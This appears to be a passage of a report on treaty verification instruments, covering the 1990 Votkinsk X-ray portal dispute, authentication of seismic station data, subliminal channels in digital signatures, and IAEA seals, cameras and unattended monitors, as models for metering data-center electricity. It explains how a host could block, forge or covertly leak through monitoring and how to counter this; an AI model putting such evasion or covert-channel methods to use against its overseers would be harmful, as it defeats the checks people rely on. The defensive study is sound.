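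The railcar stayed there for more than a week under constant watch. Two American newspaper columnists reported that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. Lifflander, who was there, denies it. He says the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the inspectors threw a foam football around. The plant's managers were more worried about money, because the Defense Ministry fined them for late deliveries. They told the Americans that they already owed $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, for help paying it.

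On the evening of March 9, plant officials announced that they would take the railcar out at once and that more missiles would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its rights under the treaty. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, presumably using one of the eight openings the Americans could demand each year. Before the railcar left, the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, where an SS-20 would have had two.

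Two more missiles left later that day. The inspectors examined those railcars by hand and objected to the lack of a scan, but the official history does not mention anyone opening the canisters.

Lifflander tells the events of March 9 in a different order. In the official history, the Soviets announced that they were taking the railcar away, and Peterson responded by asking them to open the canister. In Lifflander's account, the American commander first asked the Soviets to open the canister, as the next best thing to a scan, and they then took the railcar out and demanded that the Americans agree to its departure. His version makes the request look more like an attempt at compromise. He also says that Washington had given the team at Votkinsk full authority to decide, while the official history emphasizes the review by senior officials in both capitals.

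### The settlement

Secretary of State James Baker protested formally to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. George Look, who represented the US defense secretary on the treaty's Special Verification Commission, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin, of the Soviet defense industry, led the Soviets. The two teams spent five days going through the machine and its procedures with the people who ran the site. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles.

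The official history says that the two sides agreed on technical and operational steps to meet the Soviet concerns without changing what the Memorandum allowed the machine to do. The summary of a March 1993 US presidential report, which Hafemeister (2005) reprints in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, says that the Soviets objected to American procedures and that the Americans then modified them. Neither account lists the changes. It seems that the Americans compromised on how they would operate the machine, while the Soviets dropped their objection to its use.

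Ritter gives much of the credit to John Sartorius, a junior officer on the American team who knew the treaty text exceptionally well and helped draft the compromise. Ritter also writes that the crisis threatened to bring down the whole treaty, but he was introducing his own book about Votkinsk. Lifflander's description of the dispute as a rare low point fits better with how quickly the two sides settled.

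Lifflander writes that the American government called the incident an "ambiguity" under the treaty, not a violation, but its 1993 report lists it among Soviet violations. The change probably reflects different circumstances more than a different judgment. In March 1990, calling it an ambiguity let both governments send experts without first deciding who was at fault. By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the Senate had asked for a list of "violations or probable violations", which had no category for a disputed case.

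David Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought that none of the six INF violations on the list mattered militarily. He attributed them mostly to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, took a much harsher view of Moscow's record in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), but still wrote that the early problems with the treaty "were all ultimately resolved".

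### How far the Soviets could block the machine

The dispute could suggest that a host can block an agreed instrument whenever it likes. The Soviets had accepted the machine in a treaty and signed rules that named its manufacturers and specified its beam. They still stopped the Americans from using it, and they did not need to touch it. A scan required the host to open the railcar, fix the markers and detectors, supply data for adjusting the machine, and move the railcar into position. Soviet officials only had to leave the railcar where it was, and the Americans could not force them to move it.

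However, they did this before the machine had been in regular use and while some of its rules were still unsettled. The two sides had three months after installation, until about April 1990, to finish testing two kinds of radiation detector for checking the X-rayed zone. They also had to agree on criteria for judging a poor image. The Memorandum had no procedure for deciding when the machine was ready, so the Americans declared it ready on their own and the Soviets refused to accept this. Peterson could fairly say that his government had a right to use the machine, but the official history's list from June 1989 gave Soviet approval of the procedures as the last step before scanning.

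The refusal also hurt the Soviets by delaying a missile, bringing fines on the plant, and drawing a protest from the American secretary of state. The official history calls the dispute the one major exception to portal monitoring that otherwise developed as the negotiators had intended. The evidence from Votkinsk therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a host can delay an instrument's entry into service if the agreement leaves room to argue about whether the instrument is ready.

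A meter in a data center would depend less on the host's daily help than the X-ray machine did. Once installed on the cable, it would measure continuously, and the host would have to intervene to stop it, which might leave a trace. But the host could still object to its data storage, procedures or safety before anyone switched it on, much as the Soviets did in February 1990.

A more reassuring interpretation is that the treaty could survive the dispute because the governments had a standing commission and the inspectors could also check missiles by demanding that canisters be opened, though only eight times a year. With the canister in the inspection building open, the inspectors could see all three stages and probably learned more than they would have from two strips of an X-ray image. But three missiles left the plant in the first nine days of March, and at that rate the Americans would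 have used up a year's openings in less than four weeks.

For the other two missiles, the inspectors could confirm only that the canisters were the right size, and SS-20 canisters were about the same size. This was a small loss by the standard the Reagan administration had set for the treaty. Its adviser Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification should make it very unlikely that the Soviets could deploy a militarily meaningful force undetected. Two missiles were not such a force, but the Soviets could have hidden one if use of the X-ray machine had been blocked for a year.

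The Special Verification Commission helped mainly through work it had already done. During the first year, problems at the gate went from the site to the two governments and then to the commission in Geneva. The two countries' representatives there signed the Memorandum, which let the two sides use alternative procedures that achieved the same results until the commission agreed on them. Experts at Votkinsk could therefore have changed how the inspectors operated the machine without waiting for Geneva. Look, who led the American delegation, also served on the commission and so already knew the rules.

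But the commission had no power to rule on the dispute. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that the US-Soviet treaties set up bodies where the two sides could talk, and each government decided for itself whether the other was complying. In March 1990, a protest from one foreign minister to the other and a visit to the site produced the settlement.

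Podvig and Woolf argue that such settlements depend mostly on whether leaders want them. The timing at Votkinsk supports this. Six months earlier, Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed to dismantle a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. American officials had reportedly warned that the radar dispute could stop the Senate from approving the planned Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). START's negotiators were also watching the INF inspections closely, so a long refusal at Votkinsk could have damaged START, which Gorbachev wanted.

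The same commission failed to resolve a later dispute, when the politics were worse. In 2013 the United States complained to Russia about a new cruise missile, the 9M729, which it believed the INF Treaty banned. The commission did not formally meet about the complaint until late 2016. Russia denied the charge throughout, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### The end of monitoring at Votkinsk

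The INF Treaty allowed 13 years of inspections, which ended on schedule in May 2001. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk because START also provided for monitoring there, and that monitoring had formally begun in 1994. START expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, did not include portal monitoring. American inspectors had a right to watch the plant's gate for about 21 years.

This right ended because the INF Treaty's inspection period ran out and START later expired, not because of the 1990 dispute. Neither Ritter nor Podvig and Woolf explain why the two governments did not renew the right after START. The INF Treaty had no end date, so its ban on missiles stayed in force for 18 years after its inspections ended. During that time, each country had to check on the other with satellites and other means of its own. When the United States complained about the 9M729, its inspectors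 had had no rights under the treaty for 12 years.

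## Seismic stations for a test ban: data the host can read but not forge

The Americans at Votkinsk could put off authenticating their data because they sat beside their instruments around the clock. A decade earlier, from 1977 to 1980, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests. To police it, they planned unmanned seismic stations on Soviet and American territory that would record the shaking from underground explosions.

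The stations had to be inside each country because the shaking from a small explosion, especially one muffled by a cavity, fades into the earth's natural noise with distance. Sandia National Laboratories estimated in 1989 that monitoring a complete ban would require stations 100 to 1,000 kilometers apart. Sandia had built a working model, the National Seismic Station, in less than 18 months. It drew 150 watts from propane generators, and two 2,000-liter tanks of fuel lasted about a year.

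The talks ended without a treaty, so the Soviets never had to host these stations. The designs are good evidence of what engineers could offer a suspicious host, but weaker evidence than Votkinsk of what a host will accept.

The inspectorate needed proof that the data were genuine, because the host could intercept a station's transmissions and substitute a recording of a quiet day. Soviet officials had long suspected that Western inspection proposals were a cover for spying, and a sealed American box on Soviet soil could have used coded signals to send anything, so the host needed to read every message. Encryption would have given the Americans their proof but kept the Soviets from reading the data. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, worked on a way to meet both needs, which he called "authentication without secrecy" and described in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*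 (1985).

### From ground motion to a checked message

In Sandia's station, the seismometers and the circuit that authenticated their data were close together at the bottom of a borehole, which left the host little chance to splice a false signal between them. If someone tried to raise the package, the circuit destroyed its keys, and a radiation shield prevented anyone from probing for the keys from outside.

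The station authenticated its data in one-second blocks. In a modern version, the circuit would add the time and a message number to each block, then compute a digest, a short, fixed-length number that depends on everything in the block. Changing a single reading gives a completely different digest, and nobody has a practical way to construct another block with the same digest.

The circuit then combines the digest with its key, a long secret number, to produce a signature. Sandia's early design calculated an "authentication word" from the data and the key for the same purpose. The station sends the block in readable form with the signature attached, so the host can see the ground motion immediately.

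When the message arrives, the inspectorate's computer calculates the digest of the block it received and checks whether the signature matches. If the host had flattened the trace of a small explosion, the digest would be different and the signature would not match, and the host could not make a valid new one without the key. Gaps or repeats in the message numbers would reveal a missing block or an old one sent again. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) still lists a message counter among the basic rules for its monitoring devices, along with signing at the source and an enclosure that destroys the key if someone tampers with it.

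In Simmons's example, the station adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together. If the host made up a 64-bit message, the chance that it would decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros would be one in 65,536. Modern signatures make a successful forgery far less likely.

### Why a shared key cannot settle a dispute

The inspectorate could check one of Sandia's authentication words only by recalculating it with the same key. Anyone who held that key could also compute a valid word for an invented block of data.

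Suppose the United States had accused the Soviet Union of a secret test and shown the United Nations an authenticated record of the explosion. Soviet diplomats could have replied that the Americans had the key and had forged the record. A third government could not have told from the record which side was lying.

The Soviets, as hosts, had good reason to want the key as well, because they needed it to confirm that the authentication words contained no secret report. But with the key they could also have forged records of quiet days. Simmons describes a compromise in which the inspectorate hands over each key just after the station has used it. The host can then check past messages, but it has to trust the inspectorate until the key arrives.

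Public-key cryptography, introduced in the 1970s, lets someone check a signature without being able to forge one. The instrument signs each message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The inspectorate can give the public key to the host and to any other government. The host can then check each message before it leaves the country, and a third party can check a disputed record for itself.

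This makes it crucial to know who has the private key. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes four generations of Sandia devices that monitor sealed containers for international inspectors. The earliest generation used shared keys that staff loaded by hand, so copies existed outside the device and someone could steal them. Later generations create their own key pair and keep the private key inside. If a device detects tampering, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key, which alerts the inspectorate.

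The public key can also be a weak point. If the device sends it to the inspectorate over the facility's own network, the operator can intercept it and replace it with its own. The operator can then alter and re-sign each message, and the altered messages will pass the inspectorate's checks. Sandia's solution is to set up the device at a secure location, such as the inspectorate's headquarters, where another machine signs the device's public key before the device goes into the field. The operator can't forge that signature, so it can't swap the key unnoticed.

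Shared keys do take much less computation, which matters for a device that has to run for years on a battery, and they work with simpler electronics that are easier to examine for hidden features. An electricity meter could draw power from the site, but a suspicious host would still value simple electronics.

A host might also object that the inspectorate, which built the instrument, could have kept a copy of its private key. To address this, Simmons proposed in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) that two or more authentication systems be chained, each supplied by a different party. An American circuit might sign the data, and a Soviet circuit might then sign the result. Neither government could forge a record alone, and each would need to trust only the part it had supplied. If the Soviets published their key to cast doubt on the record,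 the Americans could still rely on their own key.

For an electricity meter, this would mean adding a signing device that belongs to the host. It would make an accusation of cheating much more convincing to other governments, but also give the host another way to stop the data, by letting its own device fail. An agreement would have to let the inspectorate keep receiving data with one signature while the two sides repaired the device that had failed.

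### Hidden bits in a valid signature

Simmons discovered that a host can be spied on even if it can read every message and check every signature, because the signature itself can carry a hidden message.

ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells how Simmons came across the problem. In the 1970s, the US military considered moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviets would never know which silos to attack. To let the Soviets count the missiles, each silo would contain a sealed unit that signaled whether a missile was present. The Soviets would supply the part that authenticated the signal. Simmons realized that they could design this part to add bits revealing which silo the signal came from. Ten bits would have been enough, since they can distinguish 1,024 locations.

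The National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. Some details of the story are doubtful. It relies on an account Simmons wrote roughly 20 years later, and one of the blog's readers pointed out that the arms treaty he mentioned did not reduce the missiles he named. The cryptographic weakness is real even if he named the wrong missiles.

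Simmons called this kind of hidden message a subliminal channel. In his simplest example, the instrument has two secret keys, and the same public key verifies signatures from both. The instrument signs with one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host sees a correct reading with a valid signature in either case. The inspectorate knows both secret keys, so it can tell which one the instrument used.

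Suppose an electricity meter reports every 15 minutes and each reading has two valid signatures. The choice of signature can leak one bit per reading, or 96 bits a day. That is only enough for 12 characters of ordinary text, but a meter that had somehow obtained a 128-bit encryption key could send all of it in 32 hours.

Many signature schemes permit far more than two signatures for each reading. One that Simmons analyzed, by the cryptographer Taher Elgamal, works like this with unrealistically small numbers:

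- Everyone knows the numbers 23 and 5. The meter's private key is 6, and its public key is 8, the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23.
- To sign a reading of 15, the meter picks a random number r that shares no factor with 22. It calculates x, the remainder of 5^r after division by 23. It then finds a number y for which 6x + ry leaves a remainder of 15 after division by 22. The signature is the pair (x, y).
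- If r is 3, the signature is (10, 7). If r is 7, it is (17, 19).
- To check a signature, anyone can calculate 8^x × x^y and 5^15 and divide both by 23. The remainders should match. Both signatures pass, with a remainder of 19.

The meter is supposed to choose r at random, but it could use r as the hidden message instead. Someone who knows the private key can put x, y and the reading into the equation and solve for r. The host does not know the private key, so it cannot tell a message from a random number. In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Simmons showed that the hidden message could be as long as the open one. He later found that the Digital Signature Algorithm, a US government standard, was even better suited to subliminal channels.

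The inspectorate needs the private key to use this large channel, so the channel would be blocked if only the meter held the key. But the meter could still leak a few bits without anyone else having the key. It could keep generating signatures until the last bit of one matched the bit to be sent, which would take two attempts on average. Hiding eight bits would take about 256 attempts, which a modern processor could easily make in 15 minutes.

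### Closing the channel

The most direct remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. Some versions of RSA have this property. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) explains that such schemes resist an attacker who secretly replaces the signing software, as long as every signature the altered software produces is valid. The host would therefore have to check every signature and hold back any message whose signature is invalid.

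This does not prevent hidden messages in the rest of the transmission. If the last digit of a power reading is mostly noise, the meter could make it odd or even to send one bit, and the signature would still be valid. The meter could also signal by sending a reading slightly early or late. A host could block timing signals by collecting the readings and forwarding them on a fixed schedule. To address bits hidden in the digits, the two sides could agree to round the readings before signing, and the host could compare them with those from its own meter on the same cable.

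Signing less often would also help. If the meter signed one file a day containing all 96 readings, it would leak one bit a day instead of 96 in the example with two valid signatures. The inspectorate would lose little by waiting a day for data on training runs that last for weeks.

Another option is to adapt the delayed key from Simmons's compromise. The meter could follow a fixed rule for choosing r and release its old private key each time it switched to a new one. The host could then recalculate every past signature and check that it matched the one the meter had sent. The host would discover a leak only afterward, but the inspectorate would know in advance that any leak would be discovered. Anyone could forge old readings once the key was released, so both sides would need to exchange copies of the records beforehand.

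Cryptographers have also designed schemes in which the host helps choose the random number, though others have found ways around some of them. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes Sandia's Red Box, which confirms that data came from genuine sensors and signs them. The host can then review the data and remove sensitive parts before passing on the rest, without undermining the inspectorate's confidence in it. This protects secrets that the host can see in the data, but it doesn't prevent information from being hidden in a signature.

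None of these remedies is perfect, and the best choice depends on what information a meter could collect. A simple meter on a data center's main supply might collect nothing worth leaking beyond the readings it openly reports. A meter beside the chips might collect other information worth leaking, so the host would have more reason to insist on taking sample meters apart, as the Soviets could do with neutron detectors.

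### When the data are genuine but the measurement is wrong

Authentication proves that a particular instrument produced the data and that nobody altered them afterward, but not that the instrument was measuring the right thing. Simmons's 1988 solution assumed a working sensor system and dealt only with manipulation of the data.

Other weapons scientists have drawn the same distinction. Marleau (2015) writes in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* that an inspector wants confidence both that "a relevant measurement took place" and that its result is true. Los Alamos National Laboratory also treats authenticating a measurement system and authenticating its data as separate tasks.

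Seismic stations have some natural protection because a host would struggle to keep the ground still around a deep borehole. A large enough explosion would also shake several stations, so one that falsely recorded no movement would stand out. An electricity meter has no such protection. If the host hid an unmetered cable, the meter would still produce validly signed readings, but they would omit part of the site's consumption.

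### The test-ban network today

Governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, but the organization set up to prepare for it, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Its stations check the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, and collect radioactive particles and gases.

Many governments would use the data, and with a shared key, any government that could check the data could also have forged them. Partly for this reason, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations.

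In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos also called for signing the commands sent to stations, protecting the sensors against tampering, and storing data at each station for a short time.

The network now works much as these papers proposed. According to *Putting the CTBT into Practice*, stations authenticate their data at the source. The *CD1.1 User Manual* from Güralp Systems, an equipment maker, describes how. A hardware module creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, which it uses to sign a digest of each data packet. The receiver uses the public key to confirm which digitizer (the device that turns the sensor's signal into numbers) the packet came from.

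Somebody also has to manage the keys. Craft warned in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* that authentication would need a system for creating and distributing them. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) showed that a command could make a station change its keys and return the new public key. The CTBTO still trains people for this work. Its April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, covered creating keys, requesting certificates that link a public key to a station, and installing them.

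This arrangement requires more trust in the host than Sandia's station did, because under the treaty the host countries own and operate the stations. A dishonest host would have a better chance of interfering with a sensor or a key, but stations in other countries might still detect the explosion. Inspectors at a data center would have no such network, so Sandia's design, in which the inspectorate controls the keys, is the closer model for a meter.

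### Signatures that have to last for decades

Most signature schemes in use today depend on mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers, that a powerful quantum computer could solve. A host with such a computer could work out an instrument's private key from the public key it already has, then forge readings without touching the instrument or its seals.

Old records would also lose their value as evidence, because a third party could no longer tell whether someone had forged them later. Governments could guard against this by exchanging digests of the data as it arrives, provided the digests remain secure.

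Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, compare the options for test-ban inspectors' tablets and list shared-key codes as resistant to quantum computers, and signatures as resistant only with special schemes. But shared keys would bring back the problem of proving anything to a third party.

The US standards agency, NIST, has selected three such schemes, called Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+. In 2025 it was evaluating 14 more, according to *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025). The candidates must resist side-channel attacks, which recover a key from clues such as how long a device takes to sign. This resistance is especially important for an instrument that spends decades in a host's building. A host that supplied a meter's electricity could try to learn the key by measuring the meter's power use,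 which is a good reason to run the signing circuit from a battery.

The new schemes also make subliminal channels harder to avoid. Galteland and Gjøsteen searched for such channels in the schemes submitted to NIST (*Subliminal channels in post-quantum digital signature schemes*, 2019). Idrassi worked out the details of one for ML-DSA, the standard based on Dilithium (*Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, 2026). Even in the smallest version of ML-DSA, a 2,420-byte signature can hide 2,272 bytes if the receiver knows part of the private key. A meter that signed a reading every 15 minutes could leak about 218 kilobytes a day, compared with 12 bytes in the earlier example.

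None of the three schemes NIST selected limits each message to one valid signature, so the host would need other ways to limit or detect leaks. Signing once a day would reduce the leak to about 2 kilobytes. ML-DSA has a version that uses no fresh randomness, so a host that later received the old private key could recalculate each signature and check that it matched.

A meter installed now could sign its data twice, with an established scheme and a post-quantum one, so that a forger would have to break both. It would also need a way to change schemes if one failed. Remote software updates would be convenient, but a host could reasonably fear that an update would change what the meter does. A replaceable signing module would be easier to accept, because the host could examine each new module before inspectors sealed it in. Inspectors would have to visit to install it, but even Sandia's unmanned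 station needed a propane delivery about once a year.

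## IAEA monitors that work without an inspector present

Dozens of governments let the IAEA run sealed instruments in their nuclear plants with no inspector present, although the Soviet Union never had to host Sandia's seismic stations. The agency could not watch so many places in person. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two each, while Votkinsk had up to 30 inspectors for a single gate.

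Each government reports how much nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors check the reports by counting and measuring the material. Between visits, seals, cameras and sensors maintain continuity of knowledge.

### One reading, from sensor to conclusion

The IAEA uses unattended instruments to count fuel bundles at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. Machines replace bundles several times a day while the reactor is running. The used fuel contains plutonium, which a state could extract for weapons, so the IAEA needs to know that every bundle reaches the storage pond.

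The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a counter with gamma-ray detectors beside the route that fuel bundles take to the pond. Each detector picks up radiation from a narrow angle, and the detectors' placement lets the counter record which way a bundle is moving. The counter can also count correctly when two bundles pass together, as they usually do. A separate monitor covers the openings that fuel should not normally leave through.

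Suppose the operator reports that eight bundles went to the pond on Tuesday. Inspectors can compare that report with the detectors' signals, which first travel along a cable to a cabinet. These signals are not yet authenticated, so the cable runs through tamper-indicating conduit, a metal pipe that inspectors can check for damage.

This pipe can be expensive to add later. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a system that had long cables with no pipe around them, so workers had to fit several hundred meters of it, along with sealed junction boxes, in the finished plant. The designers could have avoided much of this work by putting the electronics closer to the sensors, because signed data can travel over ordinary cables. At one site at least, the data cross the host country's own network and sit on its computers.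 An electricity meter that signed its readings inside its own case would need little protected cable.

The cabinet, usually between half a meter and two meters tall, contains a module that digitizes the signals, a computer that stores them, and a battery-backed power supply. If the host has agreed to remote monitoring, the system sends its data to the IAEA once a day. According to an IAEA guide for governments (2014), each day's data amount to 20 to 25 megabytes and take about half an hour to send. Otherwise, inspectors review the data at the plant or carry them away on a memory device.

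The IAEA encrypts the data it transmits and generally does not give individual governments detailed data from its equipment, though it can agree to share some. Sandia's seismic stations were to send data that the host could read. Governments probably accept more secrecy from the IAEA because it is an international body that most of them belong to. Two rival states metering each other's data centers would be more like the Soviet Union and the United States.

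Once the data arrive, inspectors use software to compare them with the operator's report. If the counter had recorded nine bundles on Tuesday instead of eight, the inspectors would first look for an innocent explanation. For example, a movable lead shield or nearby welding can disturb a radiation sensor. They might check the plant's records or measure the fuel again. Only an unexplained discrepancy may lead the IAEA to determine that material is missing. Inspectors at the plant cannot make that judgment themselves. The agency issues a formal statement after analyzing all the information.

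The monitoring depends on intact equipment, so inspectors still have to visit. They check the seals on the cabinet and junction boxes and look for damage to the cabinet and conduit. Tolk and colleagues say that this can require scaffolding and that plant staff have to leave their normal work to escort the inspectors. Technicians also replace the batteries every two or three years.

### When part of the system fails

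The IAEA gives most parts of an unattended monitoring system a backup. It installs duplicate sensors and data-collection modules, puts a battery in each module, and asks the host for a backed-up power supply. One of its camera systems could run for about 48 hours without outside power, and a portable camera for up to 100 days. The agency also tests each unattended system at its headquarters for at least 90 days before installing it, a period meant to match the time between inspectors' visits.

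If the connection to headquarters breaks, the system stores its data and sends them later. The IAEA notices the break because it stops receiving the system's "state of health" data, which show whether the components are working. It then contacts the national authority, which usually asks the plant operator to look at the equipment. The operator restarts the server and, if that does not help, checks the modem and cables. According to the IAEA, restarting the server or modem solves most problems.

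Inspectors can ask the operator they are inspecting to restart their server if the data were signed before reaching it. The operator could still delay or lose a reading, but could not change it without detection. A similar arrangement could spare inspectors many trips to data centers.

Other failures interrupt continuity of knowledge. At one plant, a toolbox large enough to hold nuclear material blocked a camera's view, so the inventory had to be established again. Seals are a common source of trouble because staff can damage them by accident or have to break them in an emergency, such as a water leak. The IAEA asks operators to report damaged or broken seals at once. Tolk and colleagues say every system needs a recovery plan for how inspectors would re-establish that the equipment is authentic after a possible breach.

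When monitoring equipment fails, inspectors can usually make up for the lost data by measuring the nuclear material again. This is hardest if the failure happens while the operator is moving used fuel into dry storage, where the fuel is difficult to measure. The IAEA warns that the resulting anomaly may be impossible to resolve. Every gap in an electricity meter's record would pose the same problem, so inspectors would have a stronger case for installing two meters on each cable, with separate batteries and data storage.

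Such failures are rare. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports availability above 99.9 percent for the agency's digital cameras, unattended monitors, electronic seals and measuring systems in the year to June 2025. The agency calculates availability from failures per use, so this means fewer than one failure in a thousand uses. The figure measures reliability, not how well the equipment would resist a determined host.

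Unattended equipment can also keep working when inspectors cannot reach a site. According to the same report, it was vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge in Ukraine during the war.

### Seals and the boxes they close

The IAEA's best-known seal is a small metal cap. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) traces it to 1966, when the agency adapted a seal from the US tax authority. Before issuing a seal, IAEA staff record the random scratches and smears of solder on its inner surface. An inspector then threads a wire through the lid or door and closes the ends inside the cap. On a later visit, an inspector removes the seal and takes it back to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the record. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reports that the agency issued and checked about 16,000 of these seals a year.

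The metal seal is cheap and simple, but the inspector has usually left the plant before anyone confirms that it is genuine. Inspectors can check other seals on the spot:

- **Fiber-optic seals:** The COBRA seal uses a loop of many optical fibers. Closing the seal cuts some of them at random. When an inspector shines a light through the loop, the remaining fibers form a unique pattern, which the inspector compares with a photograph from the day of installation.
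- **Ultrasonic bolts:** These close containers of used fuel under water. Each bolt contains metal discs in a random arrangement that an inspector identifies from the echoes of sound pulses, and a part that breaks if someone removes the bolt. They can last for decades.
- **Electronic seals:** The Electronic Optical Sealing System sends a pulse of light through a fiber loop about eight times a second and records when the loop opens and closes. If someone opens its case, it erases its cryptographic keys.

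Electronic seals would be especially useful on a meter because, unlike ordinary seals, they can record when they were opened and for how long. If the record showed that someone opened the box for 20 minutes on March 14, the inspectorate could still rely on the earlier readings. Plant staff can also open and close the seal themselves when they need to, and inspectors can later compare its record with the reasons the staff gave.

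For important material that is difficult to reach, the IAEA often uses two devices that work differently, such as two types of seal or a seal and a camera. A single fault or method of tampering should then not defeat both.

A seal does not help if someone can get into the container another way. Sandia National Laboratories' overview says that the container is as important as the seal and that containers have received too little attention. The IAEA can choose the cabinets for its own instruments, but the plant owns the containers that hold the nuclear material. A data center meter would raise both problems, because the inspectorate could own the meter's case but the host would own the cables and switches around it.

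### What independent reviewers look for

The IAEA has an independent body examine every sealing system it approves, and its unattended monitors, for weaknesses. Tolk and colleagues write that the reviewers assume the adversary is the plant operator with the host state's help. This is a demanding standard because such an adversary would have the instrument on its premises for years and could use a government's laboratories to study it.

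Governments help the IAEA develop equipment through national support programs. When one country's program develops an instrument, another country's program reviews it, according to *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues. The reviewers therefore have less reason to overlook faults, and the host has some protection against a single country building in a hidden function. Approval can take several years. The paper recommends another review after any later change, because changes can introduce new weaknesses.

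The IAEA's 2011 guide describes these reviews but not their results, and a public list of weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. The agency's upgrades suggest in general terms what it wanted to improve. In 2011 it was working to make the metal seal harder to counterfeit and damage to its wire easier to detect. It was also replacing its first electronic seal, because the manufacturer no longer supported it and the new one was more secure.

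By 2025 the IAEA was replacing the metal seal with one that inspectors can check on site. It had also begun to replace the Electronic Optical Sealing System with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, at eight facilities in four countries. The new seal's name suggests that it uses public-key cryptography, while its predecessor relied on shared keys. A seal that passes review can evidently become outdated within a couple of decades, so an agreement on meters would need a way to replace seals without renegotiating.

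### Cameras

IAEA cameras mostly take still pictures, which use less battery power than video and are easier to review. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on the place. It has to be short enough that any removal appears in at least two pictures, so that inspectors can see which way the object was going. For example, if moving a fuel container across the camera's view takes at least 20 minutes, a picture every five minutes is ample.

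The camera's sensor and the electronics that protect its pictures are in a sealed core, so technicians can replace other parts without making the pictures less trustworthy. Software picks out the images in which something moved, and inspectors compare these with the activities the operator reported. The IAEA has approved deep-learning image analysis at seven Canadian facilities, where it substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on reviews.

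Cameras work best in storage areas, where little happens that could look like the removal of nuclear material. The room where power cables enter a data center might suit them for the same reason. If few people have reason to touch the cables, most pictures will be identical, and a new cable should stand out. The camera would not need to see the computers either, which a host would be more anxious to hide.

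### Measuring uranium enrichment as the gas flows

Seals and cameras show whether someone has interfered with something. Other IAEA instruments continuously measure an industrial process, as an electricity meter would.

A centrifuge plant enriches uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. This share is about 0.7 percent in natural uranium, typically 3 to 5 percent in power reactor fuel, and around 90 percent in weapons. The same machines can produce both fuel and weapons material, so the IAEA needs to know how far a plant is enriching its uranium. Inspectors can take samples, but a sample shows the enrichment only at the moment it is taken.

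In 2015 the IAEA developed an online enrichment monitor that measures the uranium gas as it flows through a pipe. A detector made from a sodium iodide crystal counts gamma rays from the uranium-235. The count is not enough by itself, because it also rises when there is simply more gas in the pipe. The monitor therefore measures the pressure and temperature of the gas as well. In a fixed length of pipe, the total amount of gas is roughly proportional to its pressure divided by its absolute temperature, so:

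enrichment = k × C × T / p

Here C is the gamma-ray count per second after subtracting background radiation, T is the absolute temperature, p is the pressure, and k is a constant that depends on the pipe and the detector. Suppose the monitor counts 100 gamma rays a second when the enrichment is 3.5 percent. If the count and the pressure both double at the same temperature, the pipe contains twice as much gas and the enrichment is still 3.5 percent. If only the count doubles, the enrichment has risen to 7 percent.

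A false pressure reading would spoil this result just as a false count would, so all the components are in sealed boxes connected by special tubing, with paint that shows any tampering. An electricity meter has the same weakness because it calculates power from both voltage and current, so inspectors would have to protect both measurements.

The IAEA first used the monitor in January 2016 at Natanz in Iran. Iran later ended the agency's access to it. The monitor can store its results or send them to headquarters in real time, and Fournier expected it to reduce the number of samples inspectors had to take. It measures only what passes through the pipe it is attached to, just as a meter on one cable measures only what passes through that cable.

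An older IAEA instrument, the continuous enrichment monitor, revealed less about the plant. It checked only that the uranium was low-enriched, sent an alarm if it could not confirm this, and reported its own condition twice a day. A data center meter could similarly report only whether the facility had stayed below an agreed limit. A host might accept such a meter more easily, but inspectors would have no figures to compare with the operator's records.

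### Measuring a reactor's power from its cooling water

The IAEA's closest equivalent to an electricity meter is the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which measures how much heat a research reactor produces. A reactor running at higher power splits more atoms and releases more neutrons, which can turn uranium into plutonium. An operator who wanted to make plutonium secretly might therefore run the reactor at a higher power than declared.

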